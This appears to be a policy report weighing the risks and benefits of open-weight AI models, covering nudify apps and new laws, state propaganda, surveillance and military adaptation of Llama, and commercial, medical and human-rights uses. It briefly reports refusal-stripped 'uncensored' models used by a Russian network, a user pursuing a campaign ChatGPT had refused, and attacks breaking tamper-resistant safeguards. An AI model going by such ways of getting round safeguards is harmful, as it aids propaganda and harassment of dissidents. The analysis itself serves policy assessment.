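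**App stores, search engines and advertising** help people without technical skill find nudify apps and similar services. Members of the public told the IWF that they had reached abusive chatbot sites by clicking on advertisements on mainstream social media. Removing those advertisements might well stop a 14-year-old who had never thought of looking for such sites, but it wouldn't stop a determined offender. People who lose one source can also move to another. When Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, many of the forum's roughly 90,000 subscribers moved to a dedicated site that became larger than the original.

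American state attorneys general have written to payment firms and search engines about this trade. Cutting off payments could hurt nudify apps, which exist to make money, but would probably do little to discourage the individuals who make models of celebrities. Users had tipped the makers of all 34,439 Civitai models roughly $1,500 in total, or about four cents a model, according to the Oxford study's figures.

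**Platforms.** NCMEC sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and the images and videos came down after an average of 2.6 days. Its Take It Down service also gives participating platforms a digital fingerprint of an image, so they can recognise copies without the child having to send the picture to each platform. In 2025, people asked the service for help with more than 273,000 images and videos. Fingerprints can't identify a newly generated image that nobody has reported, and removal after 2.6 days can be too late if the victim's whole school has already seen the picture.

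In Britain, children can use a similar service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these may not have involved AI.

### What the new laws cover

Laws can target the image, the platform that shows it, or the model that made it, but only laws that target the model directly affect open-weight models.

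| Place | Images and platforms | Models and apps |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | All AI-made child abuse material is illegal, even if no real child appears in it | By October 2026, a ban on adapting or distributing models designed to make it, with up to five years in prison; measures against nudify apps |
| United States | The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images that victims report; many states have their own laws | No federal offence specific to these models as of March 2026 |
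| European Union | AI-made child abuse material is not yet illegal in every member state | A proposed directive would cover making, possessing and sharing the models |
| South Korea | Possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes is a crime; making or sharing them carries up to seven years | – |

American law is less settled than the table suggests. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that several punish whoever "creates" an image without making clear whether that means the person who asked for it, the maker of the app, or the developer of the model. Developers of open-weight models therefore can't be sure whether they could be liable under those laws. IWF points to a federal court ruling that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made child abuse material, although not its production.

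It is too early to know whether any of these laws has reduced the abuse. The British offence was still before Parliament in March 2026, so the rise in IWF's count for the first half of that year mostly predates it and isn't evidence that it failed. A later fall could mean only that offenders had moved to places where analysts can't look.

The British approach is still promising for open weights because it targets models designed for abuse and leaves general image models legal. A film studio can keep using Stable Diffusion, but someone who shares a model made to generate abuse images of a known victim commits a crime even if police find no images. The law can't undo downloads that have already happened, and it doesn't settle how much a developer must do before publishing a general model that others could adapt for abuse.

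## How do states use open-weight models for propaganda, surveillance and war?

A ban on sharing abusive image models is much less likely to deter a government than a hobbyist, because the government may control the police and courts that would enforce it. Governments also have money, staff and sometimes their own AI companies, so they may not need published weights. The weights could make their work cheaper, hide it from outsiders or let them avoid refusals, but could also add nothing if a closed or domestic model would have been good enough.

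### Watching for protests

The earlier example of a police force using a downloaded model to flag posts about protests was invented, but a similar tool came to light in February 2025. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users wrote sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, this program read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, picked out calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and sent them to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

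One account used ChatGPT to repair code that appeared to belong to the tool. The model listed most often in the code for analysis and writing was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI inferred the Chinese origin from the users' language and working hours. It saw the code and the pitches, but couldn't tell whether anyone had ever run the tool. This is good evidence that somebody was building such a system, but not that the system caught any protesters.

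Llama would have made the tool cheap and private, since a model that small runs on an ordinary computer. But the same account mentioned Alibaba's Qwen and a DeepSeek model, so the programmer knew of Chinese alternatives. Meta's release probably added very little to what he could have built with those. Having to use a closed service might not have hindered him much either. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) mentions a user who asked ChatGPT to design a system for watching "key persons" on social media. The model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing the data, but no ideas for collecting it.

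Governments may save more labour by having models read posts than by having models write them. Suppose a person needs ten seconds to judge a post. A million posts then take nearly 2,800 hours. An office with 300 staff could get through them in a long working day, but two people at an embassy would need about eight months. A free model therefore changes much more for the embassy, or for a poor government, than for a large police bureaucracy. (Dissidents can run the same models, too.)

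### A police campaign against critics

Chinese police appear to have both the large staff and the models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who kept asking the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign critics. The reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. These included filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended and, once, posing as American immigration officials to warn a dissident about public statements.

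According to the reports, the teams used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and write posts, mostly with open-weight models on their own machines. One monthly report mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a model that recognises objects in images. OpenAI couldn't confirm any of this, but it confirmed some of the user's other claims by searching the internet. For example, the user had described a false obituary and gravestone photographs of a living dissident, Jie Lijian, and such material had circulated in August 2023. Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor Qwen2.5 existed then, so the police didn't need them for this kind of harassment.

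In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a report on a campaign that broadly followed the rejected plan. OpenAI doesn't know whether the user turned to a local model after the refusal, and a team of this size could have written the plan without any AI. Either way, the refusal delayed the campaign by two weeks at most.

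Running models locally let the police keep their work secret from foreign companies. They could probably have done the same with a closed Chinese model, because few Chinese companies could refuse them, so it is hard to see what they gained from the weights being published.

### CopyCop's own servers

The strongest case that published weights have had an effect comes from Russia. CopyCop is a network of fake news sites that the security company Recorded Future has followed since 2024. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 new sites in under nine months of 2025, aimed mainly at the United States, France, Germany and Canada. Most of the sites' articles are real news stories rewritten by a language model. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU,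 Russia's military intelligence agency.

No AI company could see the network's prompts, so Recorded Future had to work out from other clues which models it used:

- Some articles went online with stray remarks from the model still in them. One gave January 2023 as the limit of its knowledge.
- At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on.
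- A French television interview showed a program of his that called software for running models locally.
- A login page for such models appeared on a web address with ties to him.

These clues are good evidence that Dougan runs his own models. Recorded Future also names two likely candidates, both 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama that other people had modified to remove refusals, but this is closer to a guess. It picked them because they were the most popular of their kind. The knowledge date is two months off, and the report's description of the original model switches between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The claim that the GRU paid for the servers comes from the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury.

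Open weights plausibly helped Dougan. He complained in Moscow that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news", which suggests that no Russian model had satisfied him. A model derived from open weights would write what he wanted, and nobody could ban his account. A closed Western service would have written better but might have cut him off.

This lowered the quality of his articles. Recorded Future believes that removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions, which would explain why remarks such as a request for "additional context" ended up in published articles. Readers who see such a remark will know that a machine wrote the article. Newer open-weight models follow instructions better, so this problem is probably shrinking.

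### Why these cases came to light

The Chinese cases became public because people working with open-weight models also used ChatGPT. OpenAI would have found nothing if the programmer had fixed his own code and the police officer had polished the reports with Qwen. Dougan avoided monitored services but left errors in his articles and showed his code on television.

This gives a skewed sample of state activity. It over-represents careless operators and those who mix several models, and it misses disciplined teams that work entirely on their own machines and proofread the results. Beyond the handful of known cases, there could therefore be a handful of others or hundreds.

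Mixing models is common, at least among the operators OpenAI catches. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding people who used several models for one purpose. One Russian operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) adds that a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research automated phishing they wanted to run on DeepSeek. In cases like these, OpenAI sees only the preparation, because the rest of the work happens on another model, possibly where no one can see it.

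Even the part OpenAI sees can be misleading, because much of it consists of reports from subordinates to their bosses, and subordinates have an incentive to exaggerate a campaign's size and success. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in warnings about open-weight models, as in the dispute over GLM-5.3, although it has published many embarrassing cases involving its own models.

Still, investigators can learn a lot from a monitored service. In *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, Huo (2026) describes how Russian operatives' updates to their bosses exposed campaigns that nobody had publicly attributed to Russia. Investigators lose this kind of evidence when operators switch to a downloaded model, and an assessor should count that loss as a drawback of publishing the weights.

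Some operators seem willing to let an AI provider watch them. In a June 2026 report, OpenAI described two Chinese influence campaigns that had used ChatGPT to produce comments and cartoons about American electricity prices, tariffs and technology. The operators could have used capable Chinese models for free, and they had to disguise their location to reach ChatGPT. OpenAI said it couldn't determine why they used it. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote more natural English or drew better cartoons, or perhaps the staff just liked it. Whatever the reason, these operators didn't value secrecy enough to switch.

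### Output, reach and persuasion

A language model lets a propagandist publish more. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues doubted that propagandists were limited by how much they could write, and cases since then mostly support that doubt.

CopyCop, the clearest example of high output, was publishing over 19,000 articles a month in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. That June, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that social media users had shared the new AI-written articles little, if at all. The network registered 35 American-themed sites in January 2025. By the time of a later report, only six of them had carried an original CopyCop story or appeared on social media, and the other 29 were just republishing rewritten news.

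Recorded Future nevertheless calls CopyCop's impact significant compared with other Russian networks, which is consistent with the low figures. The stories that spread are fabricated scandals, often with a fake video or fake whistleblower, which sympathetic influencers then promote. The thousands of rewritten articles mainly make the sites look like real newspapers. Dougan uses the text model on his own servers to help with this background material, so the model probably accounts for only a small part of the network's influence.

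In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user connected to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had used ChatGPT to write seven posts from one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. A post from an account with over 600,000 followers had more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers had 57. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the posts. Six posts are a tiny sample, but the result fits the view that Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, gave NPR in 2024, that AI increased the volume of propaganda without solving the harder problem of distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

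OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, according to how far the material spreads beyond the operators' own accounts. Four operations from its 2026 reports cover most of that range. Those reports include *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026).

| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | What happened | Rating |
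|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" (China, June) | Comments and cartoons | Little or no response | 1 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia, August) | Posts that promoted a fake think tank | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Rybar (Russia, February) | Posts for its own and other accounts | Wide spread on social media, but not in mainstream news | High 3 |
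| "Dark Clark" (Russia, October) | Mostly internal reports | Some claims drew official denials | 5 |

All four operations used a closed model, so none of them needed published weights. The highest-rated one, a Russian operation, relied least on AI for its public material. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write to an unknown superior. They had set up a research centre in Latin America whose local staff didn't know who they were working for. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that those staff seem to have written much of the centre's published research themselves. ChatGPT did help with fake leaked documents, which can do more damage than a large number of dull comments.

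Propaganda can reach many people without persuading them. A person may share a false story because it is funny or outrageous, or to debunk it. None of these investigations measured whether anyone changed their mind or their vote, so they don't show whether the propaganda worked, with or without AI.

Harassment can work without persuading anyone. In one of the Chinese status reports, police claimed more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments. But they also claimed to have used over 50 fake accounts against a single pro-Taiwan user, with hostile comments, terrorist images and false complaints. That many accounts could make one person's life miserable, even though they would go unnoticed in a national election. According to the reports, some targets posted less or stopped entirely. OpenAI couldn't verify most of this, and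 three of the accounts under attack were still active at the end of November 2025.

A model that produces abuse in bulk is therefore more worrying when a government aims it at a few individuals than at a whole electorate. The human rights method described earlier would reflect this, since it ranks a severe harm to one dissident above a slight annoyance to thousands of readers.

### Military research in China

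In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper about a model called ChatBIT. A Reuters report, carried by The Japan Times (2024), drew wide attention to the model. The researchers had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to collect intelligence and answer questions that might help a commander. They trained it on only 100,000 records of military dialogue, according to The Decoder.

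Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, in tests that compared their answers with reference texts. ChatBIT also correctly answered a question about an American army laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong. Cheung concludes that such work is improving China's defences, but the evidence seems too weak to support this. Vicuna was easy to beat by mid-2024, and a good score in a research paper doesn't mean that any officer used the model.

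Other Chinese work on Llama was equally far from use in combat. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 in a simulation of radar jamming and improved the simulation's own score by about 25% to 31%. A team at the arms company NORINCO explored using it for simulated soldiers in training exercises. Police in the city of Yueqing were studying how language models could summarise reports and suggest which incidents to deal with first.

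Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* draws on a wider set of patents, purchase records and articles. It finds that the Chinese military has very likely adapted foreign and domestic models for intelligence work, including ones from Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai, and that it very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. But the evidence that it uses DeepSeek for intelligence is a contractor's claim to have supplied such a model, which may be advertising. In a June 2024 study that appears to be the ChatBIT paper, some of the military's own researchers warned that language models make up too much to be used directly on open-source intelligence. Recorded Future considers it unclear how far the military will adopt these tools and whether they will work.

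Meta's licence forbade military use. As Cheung points out, that stopped none of these researchers, and it's hard to imagine how Meta could have enforced it against the Chinese army.

### Military use in the United States and its allies

Meta's licence terms had some force for the American government and its allies, unlike in China. In November 2024, Meta changed its rules to let American defence and security agencies use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen, the Deccan Herald reported. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, announced that Meta was extending the offer to more allies in Europe and Asia and to NATO and EU institutions.

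OpenAI's gpt-oss models drew similar interest. *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, mentions the appeal of systems that work offline and that the military can adapt. In May 2026 the Pentagon cleared eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, including two, Nvidia and Reflection AI, mainly for open models. TechSpot explains that the military can inspect and modify Nvidia's Nemotron models. Reflection AI had less to offer at that point, since Beam was still six months away.

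The same list included closed models from OpenAI and Google. Evidently, a government that can negotiate with a company can also run that company's closed models on secure networks, so the secrecy that open weights allow helps the Pentagon less than it helps Dougan.

Independence from suppliers may be the larger benefit of open weights for an army. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, attributes Anthropic's absence from the deals to a dispute over its safety restrictions on military use. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, calls it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and describes open source as a new effort for the department. A company can try to limit how an army uses a closed model, and can stop supplying it if the two disagree. It has far less say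 over weights the army already holds. Anyone who thinks the company's limits were protecting people will count this independence as a risk.

### Does a state that trains its own models gain from foreign ones?

China's military researchers probably gained from Llama in 2023 and 2024. It gave them a good, free base model, which they thought worth adapting even though they considered its Chinese weak. It mainly saved them time, because the army could build on domestic models once DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing strong ones. By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was ahead of the best American one, so another American release would add little to the general ability of the models available to China.

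A foreign model could still help with particular tasks. Recorded Future warns that Chinese analysts may get less objective answers from a model that has to conform to Communist Party ideology. A foreign model would give them a second opinion, though Chinese police researchers have worried that ChatGPT could bring Western values into intelligence work. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the US military's cyber force is building systems that let its operators switch between models, and that it is open even to models from other countries.

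Chinese open-weight releases don't help China's own police or army much, because the government has enough power over Chinese companies to get their models even if they are never published. The releases matter more to governments that have neither an AI industry nor a supplier willing to sell to them. Such a government could download a model and use it to watch its critics without the developer knowing. None of the cases here involves a government like that, but given how these cases came to light, their absence is weak evidence that it isn't happening.

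Publishing a model can also serve a state's interests abroad. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China described Chinese open-weight releases as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. They cited an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which the United States later paid billions of dollars to replace. The committees also found that American companies choose the models because they are cheap, adaptable and good, and those reasons would apply whatever Beijing intended. The permanence of a release also limits the dependence it can create, because Beijing could keep future versions at home but couldn't take back the ones that foreign companies already have.

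## Which uses benefit from open weights, and by how much?

A company that picks an open-weight model because it is cheap gains something from the release, and an assessor can estimate that gain in the same way as a risk. The formula needs only small changes:

marginal benefit = Σᵢ Nᵢ × (pᵢ − bᵢ) × Vᵢ − added costs

N is now the number of times users of type *i* attempt a task in a year, and V is the value of a success. The added costs are mostly servers and staff, which somebody has to pay for even if the weights are free.

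The baseline matters as much here as it did for fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's doctors write 40,000 discharge letters a year. An open-weight model on the hospital's own servers saves five minutes a letter, and a closed model under a privacy contract would save six. The open-weight model then saves about 3,333 hours a year compared with having no AI, but about 667 fewer than the closed model would. The comparison with the closed model is the relevant one unless something prevents the hospital from signing the contract.

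### What people use open-weight models for

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the service's tokens. Roleplay (interactive stories, characters and games) made up roughly 52% of open-weight tokens and programming 15–20%. Translation, general knowledge and education had smaller shares.

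The researchers never saw what people wrote. OpenRouter's software sorted about 0.25% of prompts and answers by topic, all from customers who had agreed to this in return for lower prices. People with something private to discuss were presumably less likely to agree. The roleplay group also included a category for adult content, so the 52% includes both games and sexual chat in unknown proportions. People who enjoy interactive stories do benefit from them, but the benefit is hard to value.

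The mix has probably changed since. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% at the start of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, which implies they cost roughly ten times as much per token. Most of the growth came from agents, which sent 79% of tokens in November but made only 21% of requests, because an agent rereads its instructions and files at every step. Token share is therefore a poor measure of how many people or tasks a model helps.

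Vercel's AI Gateway, a similar service, shows the same trend. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), open-weight models accounted for 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June, when about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran such a model in production. In *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, Kitson (2026) reports that the share was 56% in August.

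By contrast, theCUBE Research reports that among models that state their size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads from Hugging Face, and those with over 100 billion for only about 1%. People use models with fewer than a billion parameters for search, tagging and sorting documents. These models are far smaller than the ones that worry people who assess the risks of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

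Download counts are inflated, though. Hugging Face (2026) warns that automated systems repeatedly download small models. Fortune (2026) reports more than three billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, which can't all have come from new users. Half of all downloads from Hugging Face go to 200 models.

None of these sources records what happens on a private machine. Hugging Face can't tell whether someone ran a downloaded model once or a million times, and OpenRouter records only the requests that pass through it. The usage figures therefore mostly cover the people who need open weights least. Most people who use an open-weight model through a hosting service could have used a closed one, while many who run a model privately do so because they can't send their data to anyone.

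### Cheaper commercial use

The most-quoted estimate of the money at stake is $24.8 billion a year, from Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. They reached it in four steps:

1. They took 14 weeks of usage and prices on OpenRouter from the summer of 2025.
2. On each of four benchmarks, they looked for closed models that a cheaper open model had outscored.
3. They multiplied the tokens people had sent to those closed models by the difference in price. Depending on the method, switching would have cut total spending by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%.
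4. They applied the median to an estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market in 2025.

This is the amount customers could have saved by switching but didn't. Nagle and Yue also estimated what open models had already saved, based on what their users would otherwise have paid for the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. That came to between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year, at most about 5% of the potential savings. This smaller estimate is much closer to a marginal benefit, because it compares open models with the best alternative.

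The larger figure leaves out the cost of switching, as Nagle told Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* Companies build software around one model's behavior and have to rework it for another. Benchmarks may also miss qualities that customers pay for, such as reliability. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. OpenRouter also handles only about 1% of the market, so the last step, from its data to the whole market, is a big extrapolation. On the other hand, neither figure includes the value of fine-tuning or of what other developers learn from open models.

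The realised savings have probably grown a lot since 2025, as open-weight models have come to handle most of OpenRouter's traffic. The average price there fell by 84% between January and November 2026, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens. But 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, attributes only 28% of the fall to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models, and 33% to the reuse of stored input.

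The AI start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026, and its chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months, according to 许 in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI*, which cites CNBC. That forecast doesn't cover whether customers noticed any difference. In a small test of price and quality, Bloomberg and the testing firm Vals AI had seven models build the same website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked fully. The job cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5 and $11.99 with the open-weight Kimi K3, according to figures quoted in the blog post *Small Is Beautiful* (2026).

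A product can be expensive even when the tokens it uses are cheap. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. More of them used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but only 51% of the open-model users had put them into production, compared with 63% of the closed-model users. So about 40% of all the developers surveyed had an open model in production, and about 45% had a closed one. Few complained about the quality of open models. Their main difficulties were deploying, scaling and maintaining them, which the seller of a closed model does for its customers.

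### Confidential records

*Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* describes a German university hospital that ran a language model on its own servers for 322 users. Of the 91 survey respondents, 64 rated the model's reliability and speed as moderately or extremely high, and six criticised its performance. The hospital could not match the computing power of a company like OpenAI. Staff can like a tool that makes mistakes, so the ratings show that running a model locally is practical, but not that it improves care.

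There is also some evidence on quality. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* compares several models fine-tuned inside a hospital's secure systems. The best was Mixtral 8×7B, an open-weight model from 2023, which wrote clinically acceptable notes but did worse on complicated cases. The study did not measure whether the model saved doctors time or helped patients.

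Closed models have done better in direct comparisons. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, GPT-5.3 Chat beat the open-weight language models at recognising what a radiology report rules out, such as a fracture. Lanter, Meisterhans and colleagues found in *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models* that commercial models also gave the best answers to patients' questions after orthopaedic surgery.

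For a hospital, the main benefit of open weights is being able to use AI on records it isn't allowed to send elsewhere. A contract can forbid a supplier to train on patients' data, and if the law and the hospital's own rules accept such a contract as enough protection, a closed model may well be the better choice. The Pentagon has closed models on its own classified networks, but a district hospital probably lacks the bargaining power to get the same arrangement.

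Hospitals don't seem to need the largest open-weight models either, and many lack the computing equipment to run them. For that reason, *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* tested six models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on French-language records from a Swiss hospital. For radiology reports, small fine-tuned models can work on consumer hardware. They also don't change from year to year, which helps a hospital that has to check a tool before using it.

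Law firms have a similar reason to keep clients' files on their own machines. However, the hospital results are weak evidence about legal work, because inventing a precedent is a different mistake from leaving out a drug and needs a different test.

### Languages that commercial models serve poorly

CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, received 293 responses to a survey about AI. A respondent in Zimbabwe wrote that their organisation couldn't use free AI tools because the tools mostly work in English, while its audiences are more comfortable in local languages. A women's health worker or a radio station in the same position may wait a long time for a commercial developer to see a market for tools in those languages.

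The Jordan Open Source Association instead built its own model, Nuha, which detects hate speech against women in several Arabic dialects. Its staff collected social media posts and removed personal details by hand. Feminist organisations in Jordan helped decide which terms and types of abuse to include, and women who work in human rights labelled the examples. A model that flagged everything would have been useless, but the labellers found it hard to separate hate speech from lawful speech.

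Nuha shows that a small organisation can make a tool suited to its own region and publish it for others. The size of the benefit depends on how many abusive posts Nuha catches and how many harmless ones it flags, compared with a closed model given the same posts. Closed models may be catching up because Arabic has a large commercial market, but their developers are unlikely to consult Jordanian women about local insults.

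Open weights remove only one obstacle to developing AI tools. Just 37 of the 293 respondents said their organisations had any experience of developing them, and the most common obstacles were a lack of money and technical skill. Data is scarce too, and publishing a better general model doesn't change that. A South African respondent explained that written material in some languages, especially those that are mainly oral, is limited or scattered.

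### Safety and interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out why it gives a particular answer. An ordinary API returns the answer without those calculations, so outsiders need either the weights or a special arrangement with the developer.

In the attacks described earlier, researchers used model weights to show that tamper-resistant safeguards were much weaker than their designers had reported. This matters a great deal to a developer about to rely on such a safeguard. The researchers could not have run these attacks through an ordinary chatbot.

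Plenty of safety research doesn't need access to weights. The laboratory trial with 153 novices used closed models, and most studies of what a chatbot tells its users could too. Developers can also give a few trusted researchers deeper access to a closed model. But the developer then chooses the researchers and sets the terms, such as the non-disclosure agreement that covered METR's review of the gpt-oss tests. Researchers without the same access can't repeat the experiments.

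An older open-weight model is good enough for developing many safety research methods, but it is less useful for studying behaviour that has only recently become common, such as a model recognising that it is being tested. Safety research is therefore one of the few uses that clearly gains from the release of a more capable open-weight model, at least until developers of closed models give outsiders wider access.

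### Rights defenders and journalists at risk

An activist who asks a closed model to summarise witness statements has to trust the provider with the witnesses' names. In CIVICUS's survey, 56% of respondents were concerned about the privacy risks of AI, and at most 44% cited dependence on private companies in richer countries. One group in Nigeria wrote that exposing the data of LGBTQI+ people could put lives at risk.

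Many groups deal with this by keeping names and other sensitive details out of AI tools. That protects people, but it prevents the tools from helping with the most sensitive files, which a model on the group's own computer could do. These survey answers cover all kinds of AI, so they are better evidence of a need for privacy than of how many groups run their own models. About a fifth of respondents used no AI, and over half of the rest used it only in very limited ways.

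The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), a non-profit that supports activists under authoritarian governments, promotes AI that people can run and control themselves. Its newsletter, HRF's *AI for Individual Rights*, mixes this advocacy with reports of actual use:

| Reported use | Result | Did it use open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Relief fund after an earthquake in Venezuela | A foundation's director used an AI agent to build a website and an application portal; ten grants approved within a week | Not stated |
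| Hackathon of Russian activists in Berlin | The winning team built a Telegram bot that collects election data to expose fraud | Not stated |
| China Dissent Monitor | AI scans Chinese social media for protests before censors remove the posts | Not stated |
| Security check of Bitcoin software | About 6,700 possible flaws reported in under three days | Yes |

These cases show that AI can help activists, but only the last one, which is really a case of cyber defence, shows open weights being used. HRF sponsored the hackathon and funds the China Dissent Monitor, so it has a stake in their success. Its wider claim that private local models could strengthen human rights work around the world is plausible but still largely unproven.

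A later issue of HRF's *AI for Individual Rights* describes Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a high-end personal computer. Many of the groups in the CIVICUS survey can't get even a computer like that, and some lack a stable power supply. HRF also mentions two companies, Tinfoil and Maple, that offer encrypted access to DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, on their own servers. Users have to trust the encryption, but they don't need expensive hardware. This service still depends on open weights, because otherwise only DeepSeek could decide who hosts the model.

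Running a model locally doesn't protect files on a laptop that the police seize. It also doesn't remove whatever censorship a Chinese developer trained into the model, which could mislead someone researching abuses in China. And some "open-source" agents send their work to the cloud, so activists can easily believe their files are private when they aren't.

### Could something else give the same benefit?

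Each of these benefits has possible substitutes. In the table, vetted access means a developer keeps the weights and lets approved users work with the model.

| Use | Closed model with privacy terms | Smaller or older open-weight model | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper commercial use | Sometimes, as some closed models are cheap | Often, for routine tasks | No, because there are no competing hosts to lower the price |
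| Confidential records | Often, if the rules allow it | Probably, for letters and reports | Only if the model runs on the user's own servers |
| Poorly served languages | Only if the developer covers the language or allows fine-tuning | Often, if local data exist | Partly, but small groups may not qualify |
| Safety research | For behaviour, but not for internal calculations | For many methods, but not for new abilities | For a few teams |
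| Rights defenders at risk | Partly, but a government may demand the data | Probably, for summaries and translation | Poorly, because applicants have to identify themselves |

Smaller or older open-weight models could provide much of the benefit in most of these uses. People already have those models and nobody can take them away, so the next release adds less than the total value of open weights. Benefits should be measured against the same baseline as risks. If a developer counts only the risks a new model adds to those of existing models, it should also count only the benefits the new model adds, for example in hospitals.

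Small benefits can also add up over many releases. Each release may make a hospital's letters only slightly better, but the difference between the models of 2023 and those of 2026 is large.

Some benefits require the training data as well as the weights. A hospital can protect its records, and a company can cut its costs, without knowing what a model learned from. But researchers who want to know why a model learned something often need the data. O'Brien and colleagues had to train their own models and control what went into them to test whether leaving out dangerous text works. Irregular suspected that GLM-5.3 was finding software flaws from memory, and could have checked this directly with the training data. The data would also help a language group see how much text in its language a model had learned from, and whether that text was any good. Few well-known releases include their training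 data, though OLMo does.

### Why people measure benefits less often

Developers can test a model for a dangerous ability before release, using a fixed set of questions or a simulated network. The benefits are harder to test in advance because they depend on what thousands of people later do with the model, often in work that nobody has planned yet. Safety policies also commit companies to testing for certain risks, but usually not to measuring benefits.

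Harms are also easier to notice than benefits. A stolen database leads to an investigation, but nobody records the ten minutes a model saves a doctor. Developers of closed models can at least study their own customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Developers of open-weight models can't observe their users, and the users who most need privacy have good reasons not to answer a survey.

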